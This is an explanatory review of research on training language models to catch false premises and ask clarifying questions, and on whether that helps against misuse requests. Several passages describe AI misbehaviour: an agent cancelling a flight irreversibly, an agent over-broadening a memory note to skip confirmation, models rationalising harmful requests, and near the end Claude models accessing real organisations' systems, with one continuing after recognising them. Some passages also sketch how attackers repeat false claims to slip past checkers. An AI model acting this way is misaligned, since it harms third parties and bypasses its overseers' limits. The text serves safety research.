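Here *n* is the number of turns the model used before it reported the gap, and the final symbol is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The settings were *α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.7 and *γ*_d = 0.5, so each wasted turn halves the reward for detection. For an intact problem, the reward is

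$$R_{\text{complete}} = r_{\text{correct}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{needless report}]$$

The penalty *λ* was 2. Without it, a model could report missing information every time and lose nothing.

### What these rewards encourage

Suppose the base rewards, *r*_base and *r*_correct, are both 1, the model always solves a complete problem, and it can try again after a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a premise is missing, given everything the model has noticed in the problem. The table gives the reward for three behaviors.

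| Behaviour | If a premise is missing | If nothing is missing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2*p* − 1 |
| Solve first, then ask if the answer is wrong | 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85 | 1 | 1 − 0.15*p* |
| Never ask | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* |

Asking first beats solving first only when 2*p* − 1 is greater than 1 − 0.15*p*, where *p* is the probability that something is missing, so *p* must be above about 0.93. A model that is 90% sure something is missing gets a higher expected reward by answering anyway and waiting for the user to say the answer is wrong. Solving ability doesn't change this threshold, as long as the model solves equally well in either order.

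The threshold is so high because the two mistakes cost very different amounts. Asking one turn late costs 0.15, while asking needlessly costs 2. In general, asking first pays when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha\, r_{\text{base}}(1-\gamma_d)}$$

To make the model ask whenever a gap is more likely than not, the researchers would have had to lower *λ* to 0.15.

The rewards give a model that never asks a much stronger incentive to start asking. Such a model gets no reward on incomplete problems, and asking first earns more than never asking when *p* is above two-thirds. Much of the benefit probably comes from the model learning that it can ask.

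Answering first is more harmful in real use than these rewards reflect. The simulated user always says when an answer is wrong, but a person who forgot to include a number may believe the wrong answer. The first wrong answer could harm a patient asking about a dose, so training for medical use would need a larger reward for asking immediately or a smaller penalty for asking needlessly.

The exact rewards are somewhat uncertain because the pseudocode in the paper's appendix overwrites the penalty for asking if the model then solves the problem. Under that pseudocode, asking first would never lower the reward, so training would not discourage questions about intact problems. The trained models rarely asked needlessly, which suggests that the researchers used the formula rather than the printed pseudocode.

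### How well GRIL worked

The main test used 865 incomplete school mathematics problems. In each cell, the first number is the share of gaps the model detected, and the second is the share of problems it went on to solve.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, warned about gaps | Supervised fine-tuning | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% / 1.8% | 45.7% / 21.0% | 64.6% / 31.6% | 90.8% / 61.6% |
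| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% / 20.6% | 81.5% / 54.9% | 90.3% / 62.7% | 88.0% / 73.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% / 16.0% | 79.2% / 44.6% | 82.4% / 48.4% | 84.6% / 52.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% / 41.3% | 88.9% / 66.7% | 92.8% / 63.6% | 96.5% / 72.8% |

The rise from 4.6% to 90.8% overstates the effect of training, because GRIL's prompt includes an instruction to reply "insufficient information" if something is missing. A similar warning raised the untrained model's rate to 45.7%, so 45.7% is a better baseline than 4.6%.

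For most models, GRIL barely improved detection over supervised fine-tuning, and on Qwen2.5-3B it detected slightly fewer gaps. On a small Llama model, it detected 80.4% of gaps, about the same as prompting alone (80.8%). The paper reports scores of 90.8%, 93.6% and 95.5% in different places for what appears to be the same GRIL configuration, so differences of a few points mean little.

GRIL consistently helped the models solve the problems once they had the missing sentence. After detecting a gap, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.3% of the problems, and the GRIL version solved 66.9%. The GRIL version detected 90.8% of the gaps and solved 61.6% of the problems overall. With the same detection rate but the original model's 37.3% success rate, it would have solved only about 34%. Nearly half of its success therefore comes from better mathematics or better use of the reply.

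The trained models also improved on intact problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 52.0% to 69.7%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deciding whether a problem is complete makes the model reason more carefully. But half of the training used intact problems and rewarded correct answers, which would probably have raised the score anyway. Training a model on intact problems alone would have separated the two explanations.

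GRIL's most informative result is on an equal mix of intact and incomplete problems, which tests for both missed gaps and needless reports. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's detection rate for gaps rose from 41.9% to 86.1%. Its published precision implies that needless reports rose only from about 2.2% to 3.5%, so *d′* rose from about 1.8 to 2.9. The 3-billion-parameter model detected more gaps and made fewer needless reports. The fact-checking steps in Wang and colleagues' study mostly increased corrections and false alarms together, whereas GRIL made these models better at telling intact problems from incomplete ones.

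Halving the reward for each delay mostly made the replies shorter. In a separate comparison, a model trained with the halving averaged 472 tokens per reply, compared with 838 without it. It also detected 93.6% of gaps, up from 89.4%, but solved slightly fewer problems. Detection stayed high without the halving because the model still needed the missing sentence to earn the reward for solving the problem.

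The setting is much simpler than a real conversation because the model only has to report that information is insufficient, and the simulated user supplies the right sentence without needing a specific question. Other training methods reward the quality of the question. When the researchers mixed irrelevant remarks into the simulated user's replies, the 1.5-billion-parameter GRIL model solved 47.2% of the problems, compared with 12.8% for the original model and 61.6% for the GRIL model with clean replies.

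### False premises in questions about images

A model that accepts images can check a premise against the image. For *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) had one model pick out a true detail in a photograph and another write a question that assumed either that detail or a false replacement. For instance, a question might assume the wrong colour for an object.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained first on examples and then with reinforcement learning, using a method called JBA-GRPO. The model generates a group of replies to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A reply earns rewards for using the required format, for reaching the right answer and for sound reasoning, which another language model judges. Reasoning is rewarded because a model can reach the right answer by accident or contradict its own conclusion.

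Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 75.9% to 79.5%. Together with the published precision figures, this implies that the model went from catching about 64% of false premises to 70%, while its needless objections fell from about 12% to 11%. The trained model is therefore a little better at telling false premises from true ones, not just more likely to object. Li, Fang and colleagues don't report results for supervised fine-tuning alone, so it is unclear how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

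### How far the training carried over

Training on honest mistakes is much more useful if the model also learns to handle kinds of mistakes that weren't in its training data. The five studies varied widely in how thoroughly they tested this.

| Training | Test furthest from the training data | Result | Sound requests in that test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA, all pairs with replay | New questions of the same kind | 85.6% flagged | Yes, about 12% flagged |
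| Illogical drug requests | Other things with two names | Reported as similar to cancer drugs | No |
| Unanswerable maths, 10% mix | Unanswerable factual questions | 35–99% refused | No |
| GRIL | General-knowledge questions with information removed | Detection and success both rose | No |
| JBA-GRPO | New image questions of the same kind | About 70% caught | Yes, about 11% flagged |

The drug training carried over to new subjects, but the requests still contained the same kind of mistake, which was treating two names for one thing as two things. For example, a request might treat a writer and their pseudonym as two people, or Tylenol and acetaminophen as two drugs. The results therefore don't show that the models would question a wrong dose or an invented symptom.

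The gains from GRIL carried over somewhat further, to a different form of missing information. Qiu and colleagues trained models on problems with a deleted sentence, but also tested them on Fan and colleagues' formulas with undefined letters, of which DeepSeek-R1 had flagged only 6.0%. Training raised detection on these formulas from 30% to 99%. On commonsense questions with information removed, the smaller models' success rates rose by more than 18 percentage points. But the researchers had created those questions with the same deletion method, and a sentence missing from a short puzzle leaves a more obvious gap than a detail a real user never thought to mention.

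Shi and colleagues' test questions differed most from the training problems. They trained their models on mathematics and tested them on unanswerable factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" The researchers take the high refusal rates as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that wasn't mathematics would have scored just as well.

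Every test in the table that used a new kind of request has the same gap. The two studies that measured needless objections to closely matched questions used questions made in the same way as their training data. A few hundred ordinary factual questions would be enough to fill the gap for Shi and colleagues' models. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered most of them while still refusing 99% of the impossible questions, that would be good evidence that it had learned to tell ordinary questions from impossible ones.

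## Training models to ask before answering or acting

GRIL's models only had to report that something was missing, but real users have to be told what it is. To clarify well, a model must therefore recognise when a request is too unclear to answer and ask the question that will get the missing information.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives an example of why knowing when to ask isn't enough. A user with a financial table asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user means 2019. A prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user just repeated that the question was about the operating loss carryforward. The model then answered 131,028, apparently by adding the two years together. A model trained with the paper's CIGAsk method asked which period the user meant and gave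 the right figure, 73,260.

The example slightly understates how useful a vague question can be, because the researchers had instructed the simulated user to push back on such questions and never to volunteer details. A real person might have mentioned the year. Still, a vague question leaves the user to work out what needs clarifying.

### How CIGAsk rewards a useful question

CIGAsk uses reinforcement learning. The model can ask up to three questions before it answers, and GPT-4o plays a user who knows what the request meant. The final answer earns a reward for its word overlap with the correct one, but that reward doesn't show which question helped. Li and colleagues therefore added a reward for each question, called counterfactual information gain. A frozen copy of the model, which training never changes, estimates how likely the correct answer is with the user's reply in the conversation,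 and again with the reply blanked out:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t} \setminus u_t)$$

Here *y*\* is the correct answer, *h* is the conversation up to that point and *u*ₜ is the user's reply. The researchers limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiply it by 0.3. The table shows this calculation for the carryforward question with invented probabilities, assuming the frozen copy assigns the right figure a 40% probability without the user's reply.

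| Question and reply | Chance of the right answer with the reply | Gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which period?" "2019." | 90% | ln(0.90/0.40) = 0.81 | 0.24 |
| "More context?" The user repeats the request. | 42% | ln(0.42/0.40) = 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "Which period?" "2018," by mistake. | 5% | ln(0.05/0.40) = −2.08, limited to −0.5 | −0.15 |

Freezing the copy matters because a model that scored its own questions would change the scoring as it learned. When the researchers let the model score its own questions, its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

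The gain can't teach a model *when* to ask, since it can't be measured in a conversation without a question. A second reward therefore uses labels marking which requests are ambiguous. The model earns 0.30 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.30 for failing to ask. It also loses 0.30 for asking about a clear request, and earns no bonus for answering one directly.

These values favour asking. Suppose the model thinks a request has probability *p* of being ambiguous. Counting only the bonus, asking earns 0.3*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) on average and not asking earns −0.3*p*, so asking pays whenever *p* is above one third. If asking also improves the answer to an ambiguous request by 0.5, the threshold falls to about 21%, whereas GRIL's reward favours asking first only above about 93%. (The training also rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so the real threshold will differ.)

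### CIGAsk against prompting

The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous. All versions below use Qwen2.5-7B, and the answer score runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
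| Prompt to choose whether to ask (ReAct) | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer reward and gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer reward and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk (all three) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ReAct model asked more often about clear requests than ambiguous ones. CIGAsk's rates give a *d′* of about 1.8, so it can tell them apart fairly well. But training with the answer reward alone produced nearly two-thirds of its improvement over ReAct, and that model hardly ever asked questions. Most of that two-thirds must therefore come from better answers rather than better questions.

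The bonus had a much larger effect than the gain on how often the model asked questions. The gain seems to have improved the questions, since adding it to the other two rewards raised the score on requests the model had asked about from 0.700 to 0.768.

It is unclear how reliable these differences are, because each figure comes from a single training run. When Li and colleagues changed the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, the answer score dropped to about 0.70, lower than with no bonus (0.736). The theory does not predict that a small bonus would be worse than none. Either the method is very sensitive to the bonus size, or scores vary a lot between runs. If scores vary that much, a gap of 0.05 between two rows may be due to chance.

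CIGAsk also asks many needless questions. If 16 of every 100 requests were ambiguous, it would ask for clarification on roughly 14 of those and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly 60% of its questions would be unnecessary. The same recipe worked better on Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, and still scored 0.774. On two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on, the Qwen version asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4%, so the frequent asking didn't spread to every kind of question.

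The bonus depends on someone labelling requests as ambiguous or clear. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, replace the labels with disagreement. Several language models answer the same request, a program groups answers that mean the same thing, and the spread across groups gives an entropy score:

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. A score of 0.45 or more marks the request as unclear. With five models and natural logarithms, one dissenting answer gives 0.50 and would be enough. Models can also disagree because a perfectly clear question is hard, so a further model judges whether the request itself leaves something out, and another settles any conflict.

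### Why copying good conversations often fails

In the table, supervised fine-tuning improved the answers, but the model never asked a question, even though its training conversations contained clarifications. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found an even worse result in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*. They took professional writing tasks from 25 fields, such as medicine and law, and hid the recommended procedure and the required format. The model being tested could ask a simulated user up to five questions. GPT-4o then wrote the document, and a judge checked it against a list of requirements. Because GPT-4o always did the writing, differences in the results between models that asked questions reflect what those models found out.

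In reinforcement learning, each question earned a reward of 1 if answering it required any of the hidden text and 0 otherwise. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used a different reward for tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants. The model earned points for formatting a clarification correctly and for the clarification's quality, which another language model judged.

| Study and measure | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
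|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, requirements met | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o, requirements met | 0.51 | 0.47 | – |
| Acikgoz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, tasks completed | 25.6% | 28.8% | 46.2% |

The drop may come from how Huang and colleagues made their training conversations. They gave a language model the hidden information and had it write the conversations, so it did not have to work out what was missing before writing the questions. A model trained to imitate those questions does not get that information, and can learn their style without learning how to find what is missing.

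Acikgoz and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples. Each pair contrasted a conversation that succeeded through clarification with one that failed without it. The trained model completed 45.7% of tasks, almost as many as with reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning can work too if the examples isolate the decision the model has to learn. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) taught a model when to stop asking questions in simulated medical consultations. The researchers looked for the question and answer that sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis, then made a second version of the conversation with a less useful exchange in its place. The model learned to stop in the first version and continue in the second, with a written reason for each. This did better than other fine-tuning methods. As with FalseQA's matched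 questions, the pairing prevents the model from relying on shortcuts such as the length of the conversation.

### What a question costs

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Acikgoz and colleagues penalized the model for asking questions. As written, Huang and colleagues' formula even gives full reward to a question that draws out information an earlier question had already revealed. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that their own reward could encourage long or repetitive questions. That didn't obviously happen in their test, where conversations shortened from 8.12 turns to 5.82 on average, probably because a good early question prevented later confusion. However, they didn't count needless questions, and conversations can become shorter on average while still containing some.

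*When and What to Ask* (2026) applies a penalty of 2.0 for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that targets nothing missing. A model that can't produce a useful question is therefore still penalised less for asking something than for answering too early.

A direct price per question appears in Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*. Their reward is

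$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions} - \beta \times \text{words in the answer}$$

with accuracy out of 100. The model sees both prices in its prompt. Asking pays only if it raises expected accuracy by more than *α*.

One request in their data asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could mean the men's team or the women's. Suppose the two are equally likely, the model knows both answers, and giving both adds ten words. Ignoring words common to all three responses, a guess scores 50 on average, asking scores 100 − *α*, and giving both answers scores 100 − 10*β*. At *α* = 20 and *β* = 1, the model should give both answers. If *β* rises to 4 and *α* stays at 20, it should ask. At *α* = 60 and *β* = 6, it should guess.

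Trained models adjusted to the penalties, including ones not used in training, but prompted models did not, even when they reasoned about the penalties first. For each request, the researchers picked the strategy with the highest average reward across all the request's possible meanings, because a lucky guess would otherwise have taught the model that guessing carries no risk.

A limit on the number of questions has a different effect from a penalty for each question. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained Qwen3-8B to help people describe images. They hid between 1 and 15 details of a long description, allowed one question per hidden detail, and rewarded the model for the share of details its final description recovered. With a patient simulated user, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without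 questions, the trained model recovered 13.6%, so almost all of the gain came from asking.

With no penalty for length, the model put more into each question. In the simulated tests, questions grew by 22 to 37 words and answers by 7 to 10. A rule that counts questions can therefore reduce the number of exchanges but make each one longer.

When the trained models could decide for themselves when to stop asking, with up to twice as many questions available, they stopped too soon. One version asked about 1.9 fewer questions than under the fixed limit, and average recovery fell by between 7 and 13 percentage points across the tests. The models weren't penalised for asking more questions, so they probably stopped early because training had always fixed the number of questions and they had never practised deciding when to stop.

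A version trained with users who might quit partway did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones (65.9% of details versus 69.1%). One might have expected training with users who might quit to teach the model to ask the most important question first.

The researchers also tested the patient-trained model with 76 people, who each tried to recreate six pictures. They answered 2.81 questions per round with it, compared with 4.90 with the untrained model, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their dialogues were longer, at 267 words compared with 195. Their images came closer to the target, though the improvement in similarity was small, averaging 0.016 compared with 0.0085. This is the best evidence here that questions learned from simulated users also help real ones.

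### Before an action that is hard to undo

A user can reject a bad answer, but an agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks, may do damage before anyone reads its reply. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancelled first, found that no suitable seat existed, and then told the user, who now had no flight.

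The researchers tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is sound, and the other has a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that acts and then objects fails the changed task. A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%.

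This was an evaluation and involved no training. About half the tasks require only a report, so the 59.5% doesn't measure how often agents were careful before irreversible actions. It also doesn't show how often they asked questions, because refusals and questions both count toward it.

How willing an agent should be to ask depends on the damage a mistake would do. If *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *α* the cost of a question, asking is worthwhile when

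$$p > \frac{\alpha}{L}$$

Suppose answering a question takes the user one minute. If a mistake would take five minutes to fix, the agent should ask when it is more than 20% likely to be wrong. If the mistake would take ten hours to fix, the agent should ask even when that likelihood is only 0.2%. The rewards in CIGAsk and SpeakRL are the same for every mistake of a given kind, regardless of the action's consequences. Berant and colleagues' adjustable penalty for asking could come close to this rule if a developer lowered it before risky actions, but they tested it only on question answering.

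An agent that normally asks before acting may have saved an instruction not to. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file from a development machine, the agent asks for confirmation, and the user says not to bother. The agent saves a note that the user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", which is far broader than what the user said. The agent is later asked to remove a step that reapplies access rules to shared storage. Without the note, it behaved unsafely in none of ten trials, and in the published example it asked for confirmation first. An agent that follows the note would make the change without asking.

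### The truthful user

These training methods rely on a simulated user who knows what the request meant, answers truthfully and wants the task solved. The simulated user in Huang and colleagues' work answers only from the hidden text, and the impatient user in the image study may leave but doesn't lie. The 76 human participants were also cooperative, since they could see the target picture and expected a bonus for matching it.

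Li and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. It failed in one of their checks, which replaced GPT-4o with a much weaker simulated user, Qwen2.5-3B. In a sample of eight conversations, its reply matched the intended meaning only once. When asked which expense the user meant, for instance, it named research and development, although the request concerned selling and administrative costs. CIGAsk's answer score fell to 0.677, and the share of ambiguous requests it asked about fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter simulated user whose replies matched in all eight conversations, the results were nearly the same as with GPT-4o.

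The information gain formula helps explain the drop in questions. A wrong reply makes the correct answer look less likely, so the model loses reward even if its question was sensible, as in the last row of the worked example. The formula never rewards the model for doubting a reply. Training with unreliable users may therefore teach a model to ask less, when it would do better to check the replies it gets.

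Other researchers have simulated less helpful users. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) includes users who answer vaguely, wander off the subject, contradict themselves or refuse to clarify. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) tested agents with difficult users and found that performance dropped most when users went off on tangents or sent incomplete messages. GPT-4.1-mini's performance held up best, and larger models weren't reliably more robust than smaller ones. A model can often respond to such users by asking again, but that helps much less when a user has a reason to lie.

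## Which claims in a misuse request a model can check

A misuse request often comes with claims that make it look harmless. A model that has learned to question false claims in honest requests might question these too, and then refuse. That would be transfer, meaning improvement on a kind of task that was not in the training data. The argument for expecting it has four premises:

1. Some misuse requests rely on false claims about facts.
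2. The model knows those facts.
3. Training on honest mistakes makes the model use what it knows.
4. Noticing the falsehood changes the model's response.

All four have to hold for the same request. If each held independently in 80% of cases, all four would hold in only 41%.

### What could settle each kind of claim

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to post the full text of a novel published in 2015, which it would normally decline to do because of copyright. Several claims could make the request look acceptable, and they differ in what evidence could show whether they are true.

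| Subject of the claim | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | "The copyright has expired." | General knowledge or a search |
| The user's identity or purpose | "I wrote it." | A verified account or the publisher's records |
| The agent's surroundings | "This is a closed test site, so nobody will see the post." | Logs, tools, or confirmation from whoever runs the site |
| The consequences of the action | "Nobody will lose a sale." | Often nothing until after the action |

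Training on false-premise questions mostly covers claims about the world. A model can work out that the copyright on a 2015 novel hasn't expired, but it can't use knowledge of novels or law to verify who the user is. An agent can sometimes test its surroundings, for example by trying to open the page from outside, although whoever controls the system may also control the result. Claims about consequences often combine a checkable fact, such as whether the book is out of print, with a prediction about what other people will do.

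One objection to the argument is that people can switch claims. A user whose copyright claim is shown to be false can write "I wrote it" in the next message, and many harmful requests don't need a false claim at all. The model may even supply the excuse itself. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes reasoning models that recognise a request as harmful and then assume a harmless purpose for it.

The argument for transfer can hold even if only some misuse requests rely on false facts, and not everyone will think of a better story. But if a fifth of misuse requests relied on checkable falsehoods, even a perfect fact-checker could stop no more than a fifth of them.

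### When someone chooses the falsehood

Honest mistakes are often common ones, so a model has probably seen them corrected many times in its training data. Someone who chooses a falsehood can pick an obscure subject or an event too recent for the model to know about. They can also use the most effective wording every time, while honest users' wording varies. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, models challenged far fewer false claims when the user demanded a report confirming them.

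They can also keep trying. Gemini 3 Flash missed 7.7% of false premises in one of Wang and colleagues' fact-checking tests. If *m* is the miss rate and each of *n* different claims has an independent chance of getting through, then

$$P(\text{at least one miss}) = 1-(1-m)^n = 1-0.923^{10} \approx 0.55$$

for ten claims. This is the chance that a false claim passes the check, which is higher than the chance of getting harmful help, because the model may still refuse for other reasons.

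Errors are unlikely to be independent, however. If the ten claims were rewordings of one falsehood and the checker judged them all alike, the chance of getting any past it would stay at 7.7%. Errors may also cluster by subject. Suppose the checker misses half of the false claims in 10% of subjects and 3% in the rest, which still averages 7.7%. Someone who picked a subject at random and made ten false claims about it would get at least one past the checker about 34% of the time. Someone who already knew which subjects the checker was weak on, and chose one of those, would succeed about 99.9% of the time. Compared with independent errors, clustered errors therefore lower the success rate of someone guessing blindly and greatly raise it for someone who knows the checker's weak subjects.

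A limit of three tries would cut the chance of finding a claim that works from 55% to 21% if errors were independent. The limit has to apply to each person, because otherwise a new account or conversation could reset it. Ten people who had three tries each and shared their results would have about a 91% chance of success. A developer could also treat several rejected claims for one request as a warning sign, but Gemini rejected 26% of true premises in the same test, so honest users would have claims rejected too.

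Gemini didn't have to find the premises itself, so the 7.7% figure also isn't a general miss rate. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a model running on users' own devices answered 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions without objecting. At that rate, at least one of two independent tries would succeed about 90% of the time, though this model did much worse than the similar small models in the comparison.

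Web search can fill some gaps in a model's knowledge. A better reply to the objection is that the model doesn't have to know every fact, because it can refuse to rely on a claim it can't confirm when a mistake would be serious. This would also work for identity claims. But it is a different skill from spotting falsehoods, and it would inconvenience users whose claims are true but impossible to confirm.

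### From noticing to refusing

Even if the model knows the fact, it may not use it. Chen and colleagues found that instructions to stick to the task were the main reason models left false claims uncorrected. A user might include such an instruction honestly, to save time, or dishonestly, to prevent a correction. Adding examples of these instructions to the training data would probably help with the wordings developers thought of. The training studies give less reason to expect it to help with other wordings, since most of their tests either closely resembled the training data or left out sound requests.

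The last premise, that noticing the falsehood changes the response, also may not hold. Training on honest mistakes usually teaches a model to correct the error and then help with what the user meant. But if the model explains that the novel is still under copyright and then posts it anyway, the correction hasn't prevented the misuse. The models in the MedRedFlag study often made this mistake with health questions, even when the prompt listed the false assumptions.

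When a model finds that a claim in a request is false, it should decline if it would have declined without the claim. If it would have helped anyway, the discovery may make no difference. A developer could test which case applies by deleting the claim from the request and comparing the two responses.

There is some evidence that training or prompting can change what a model does without improving its judgement of claims. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), Gemma-2-27B received false claims that called for an action, such as sending a payment, along with a user request to carry it out. The model took the harmful action in about 74% of trials after an unrelated message and in 23–44% after various warnings about misinformation, with no significant drop in legitimate actions. The paper concludes that a warning can reduce harmful actions even while making the model worse at ranking claims by credibility.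 This supports teaching models to act more carefully but weakens the case that better fact-checking is what makes them safer.

### What a clarifying question reveals

When a model can't check a claim, it can ask about it. The training methods for clarification assume a cooperative user, and Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that assumption. It can be written as

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{answer})}{P(\text{dishonest}\mid\text{answer})}=\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})}\times\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{honest})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{dishonest})}$$

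The last fraction measures how much the answer should change the model's estimate of whether the user is honest. If honest and dishonest users are equally likely to give an answer, the fraction is 1 and the estimate should stay the same.

Suppose 90% of people who tell the chatbot they wrote the novel really did, so the odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1. The rates in the table are invented.

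| Answer | Honest users who give it | Dishonest users who give it | Chance the user is honest afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I'm the author." | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A convincing story about writing the book | 60% | 50% | 92% |
| The correct contract number | 90% | 5% | 99.4% |
| A wrong contract number, or none | 10% | 95% | 49% |

The contract number is informative because the system can compare it with a record and an impostor would struggle to find it. The publication date is specific and easy to check, but it is less informative because anyone can look it up. The story is hard to fake well without help, but the chatbot has nothing to compare it with, and an impostor could ask another chatbot to write it.

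Even a wrong answer proves little here, because nearly half the people who fail to give the right number are real authors who have lost their contracts. If helping an impostor does *H* units of harm and helping a real author does *B* units of good, the model should help when the odds that the person is a real author are greater than *H*/*B*. If the harm is 50 times the benefit, starting odds of 9 to 1 are too low, but a correct number raises them to 162 to 1, which is enough.

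Asking what a text is for can be useful even when the model can't trust the answer. If the user says it is for a book club, the model can offer a summary and discussion questions, which help a real book club but are of little use to someone who lied about the purpose.

### Whether models consider a speaker's motives

A careful listener also asks what the speaker stands to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a mathematical account of such a listener. The account assumes that speakers choose their words to bring about actions with a high joint reward:

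$$R_{\text{joint}}=\lambda R_{\text{listener}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{speaker}}$$

Here *λ* is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). A rational listener gives less weight to a recommendation when *λ* is low and the speaker earns a large commission.

In simple settings, some models did this well. One experiment had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image. Like people, they moved their estimates less towards another player's advice than towards an answer they had secretly seen. In another experiment, friends, strangers and others were paid known amounts to recommend products. GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.91 with those of the rational listener, compared with 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, which are both reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the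 recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one.

The models did much worse on 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, where no correlation exceeded 0.19. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31, and they did better on short segments than on long ones.

Wu and colleagues' correlations measure how consistent a model's assessment of a product was with its own ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. A model that distrusted every advert equally could score badly without being gullible. The models tested all date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

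The larger difficulty for misuse is that a dishonest user's motive is hidden, whereas an advert's sponsor is usually obvious. A real author and an impostor both have a reason to write "I wrote it", so even the ideal listener couldn't tell them apart from those words, though it would know to give the claim little weight.

### When a correction gives something away

When a user makes an honest mistake, the best correction usually includes the right answer. This is a problem if the model is supposed to withhold that answer. Suppose a quiz chatbot must keep the answers secret, and a contestant writes, "Since the answer is Lima, tell me more about the city." If the chatbot replies that the answer is Quito, the contestant has used a false premise to get the answer.

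A plain "that's wrong" also helps the contestant, because it rules out Lima. With 16 possible answers, a contestant could find the right one after four replies by choosing claims that each split the remaining answers in half. If the chatbot corrects wrong guesses but declines to comment on right ones, the contestant can infer from a refusal that the guess is right.

The chatbot can avoid this by giving the same reply whether the guess is right or wrong, such as "I can't discuss the answer." But training that rewards clear corrections with explanations encourages a model to do the opposite. When details about a subject could help someone cause harm, a model would need to decide whether to discuss the subject before deciding whether the claim is true. Telling someone that a 2015 novel is still under copyright carries no such risk.

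### A false premise about an agent's surroundings

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. This premise was false, because a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the exercise covered. Nobody meant to deceive the models, but someone trying to do so could have written the same prompts.

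All three models noticed signs that they might be dealing with real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's system but continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. An internal research model eventually concluded that one organisation was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic in effect called the models' belief that they were in a simulation "arguably reasonable" and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after more tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their written reasoning.

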